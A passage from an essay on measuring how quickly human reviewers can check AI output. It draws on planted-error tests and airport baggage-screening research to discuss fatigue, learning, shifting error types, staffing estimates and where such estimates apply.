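The airport in Buser and colleagues' study kept planted threats rare, at 2.9% of bags, but testing a reviewer at such a low rate takes many hours when each item takes minutes. If 3% of items had planted errors, a reviewer would have to check about 1,670 items at each speed to encounter 50 errors. Testing speeds of five and ten minutes per item would take 417 hours in total, or more than ten working weeks. Much of this would be work the reviewer had to do anyway, but several reviewers would have to share it to get a quick answer.

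Reviewers may also tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes airport data in which screeners with a high workload detected 2% fewer planted threats after ten minutes, and then got worse at an increasing rate. The European Union limits screening to 20 minutes at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. A half-hour test of code review could therefore overstate how much the same person will catch later in the day.

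Learning can have the opposite effect. New reviewers may learn to recognise an AI's typical mistakes, which would raise their half-detection rate. They may also learn to recognise the planted errors, which would raise only their test scores. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' study found more of the fake threats over four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images.

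The AI may change even faster than its reviewers. A new model may make fewer simple mistakes, leaving a larger share of subtle ones. Suppose a reviewer has a ceiling of 90% for simple errors and 30% for subtle ones, with the same τ for both. If three quarters of the errors are simple, the combined ceiling is 75% and the half-detection rate is about 10 items an hour. If only half of the new model's errors are simple, the ceiling falls to 60% and the rate to about 6 items an hour. The reviewer then needs more time per item to catch half of the errors, even if there are fewer errors overall. The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the task.

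### Where the estimate might transfer

The method is most likely to work on short, repetitive AI output that a reviewer can compare with a source, such as figures copied from company accounts or data extracted from forms. Each error is in one place, and anyone who looks at both versions can recognise it. Each check is quick, so reviewers can do enough of them to see hundreds of planted errors while errors stay rare. If the firm can also plant mistakes its AI has made, it might estimate the half-detection rate to within a factor of two.

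Even a biased estimate of this speed can be useful as an upper limit, because most of the biases make reviewers look too good. Planted errors are often too easy to find, they keep reviewers alert, and tests are usually shorter than a working day. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors at 12 items an hour, they will probably miss most of the real ones at that speed too. The exceptions are inexperienced reviewers, who may improve with practice, and tests whose planted errors are unusually hard to find.

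A manager could use such a limit to plan staffing. If three reviewers each have 30 hours a week, they have 5,400 minutes in total, enough for 900 items at the example's six minutes per item. If the AI produces 1,200 items a week, each gets 4.5 minutes, and the curve predicts 42% detection.

The case against transfer is much stronger for long, open-ended work, such as a large software change or a research report. Reviewers of AI-written code have often missed security flaws because they weren't looking for them. If reviewers can recognise fewer than half of the serious errors, they won't catch half of them at any speed, so the half-detection rate doesn't exist for those errors. A test with easy planted errors will still produce a rate, and a manager who sets the pace just below it may wrongly believe that the reviewers are catching most of the serious errors. The reviewers might need different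 expertise, or a specification to check against, more than a slower pace.

Nobody seems to have tested such an estimate against people's detection of real AI errors. A firm could do this by measuring the curve with planted errors, setting a speed, and then having specialists spend as long as they need on a random sample of the work its reviewers have passed. The detection rate for real errors would be the number the reviewers caught in that sample, divided by the total that they and the specialists found. This rate would be somewhat too high, because the specialists would also miss some errors.
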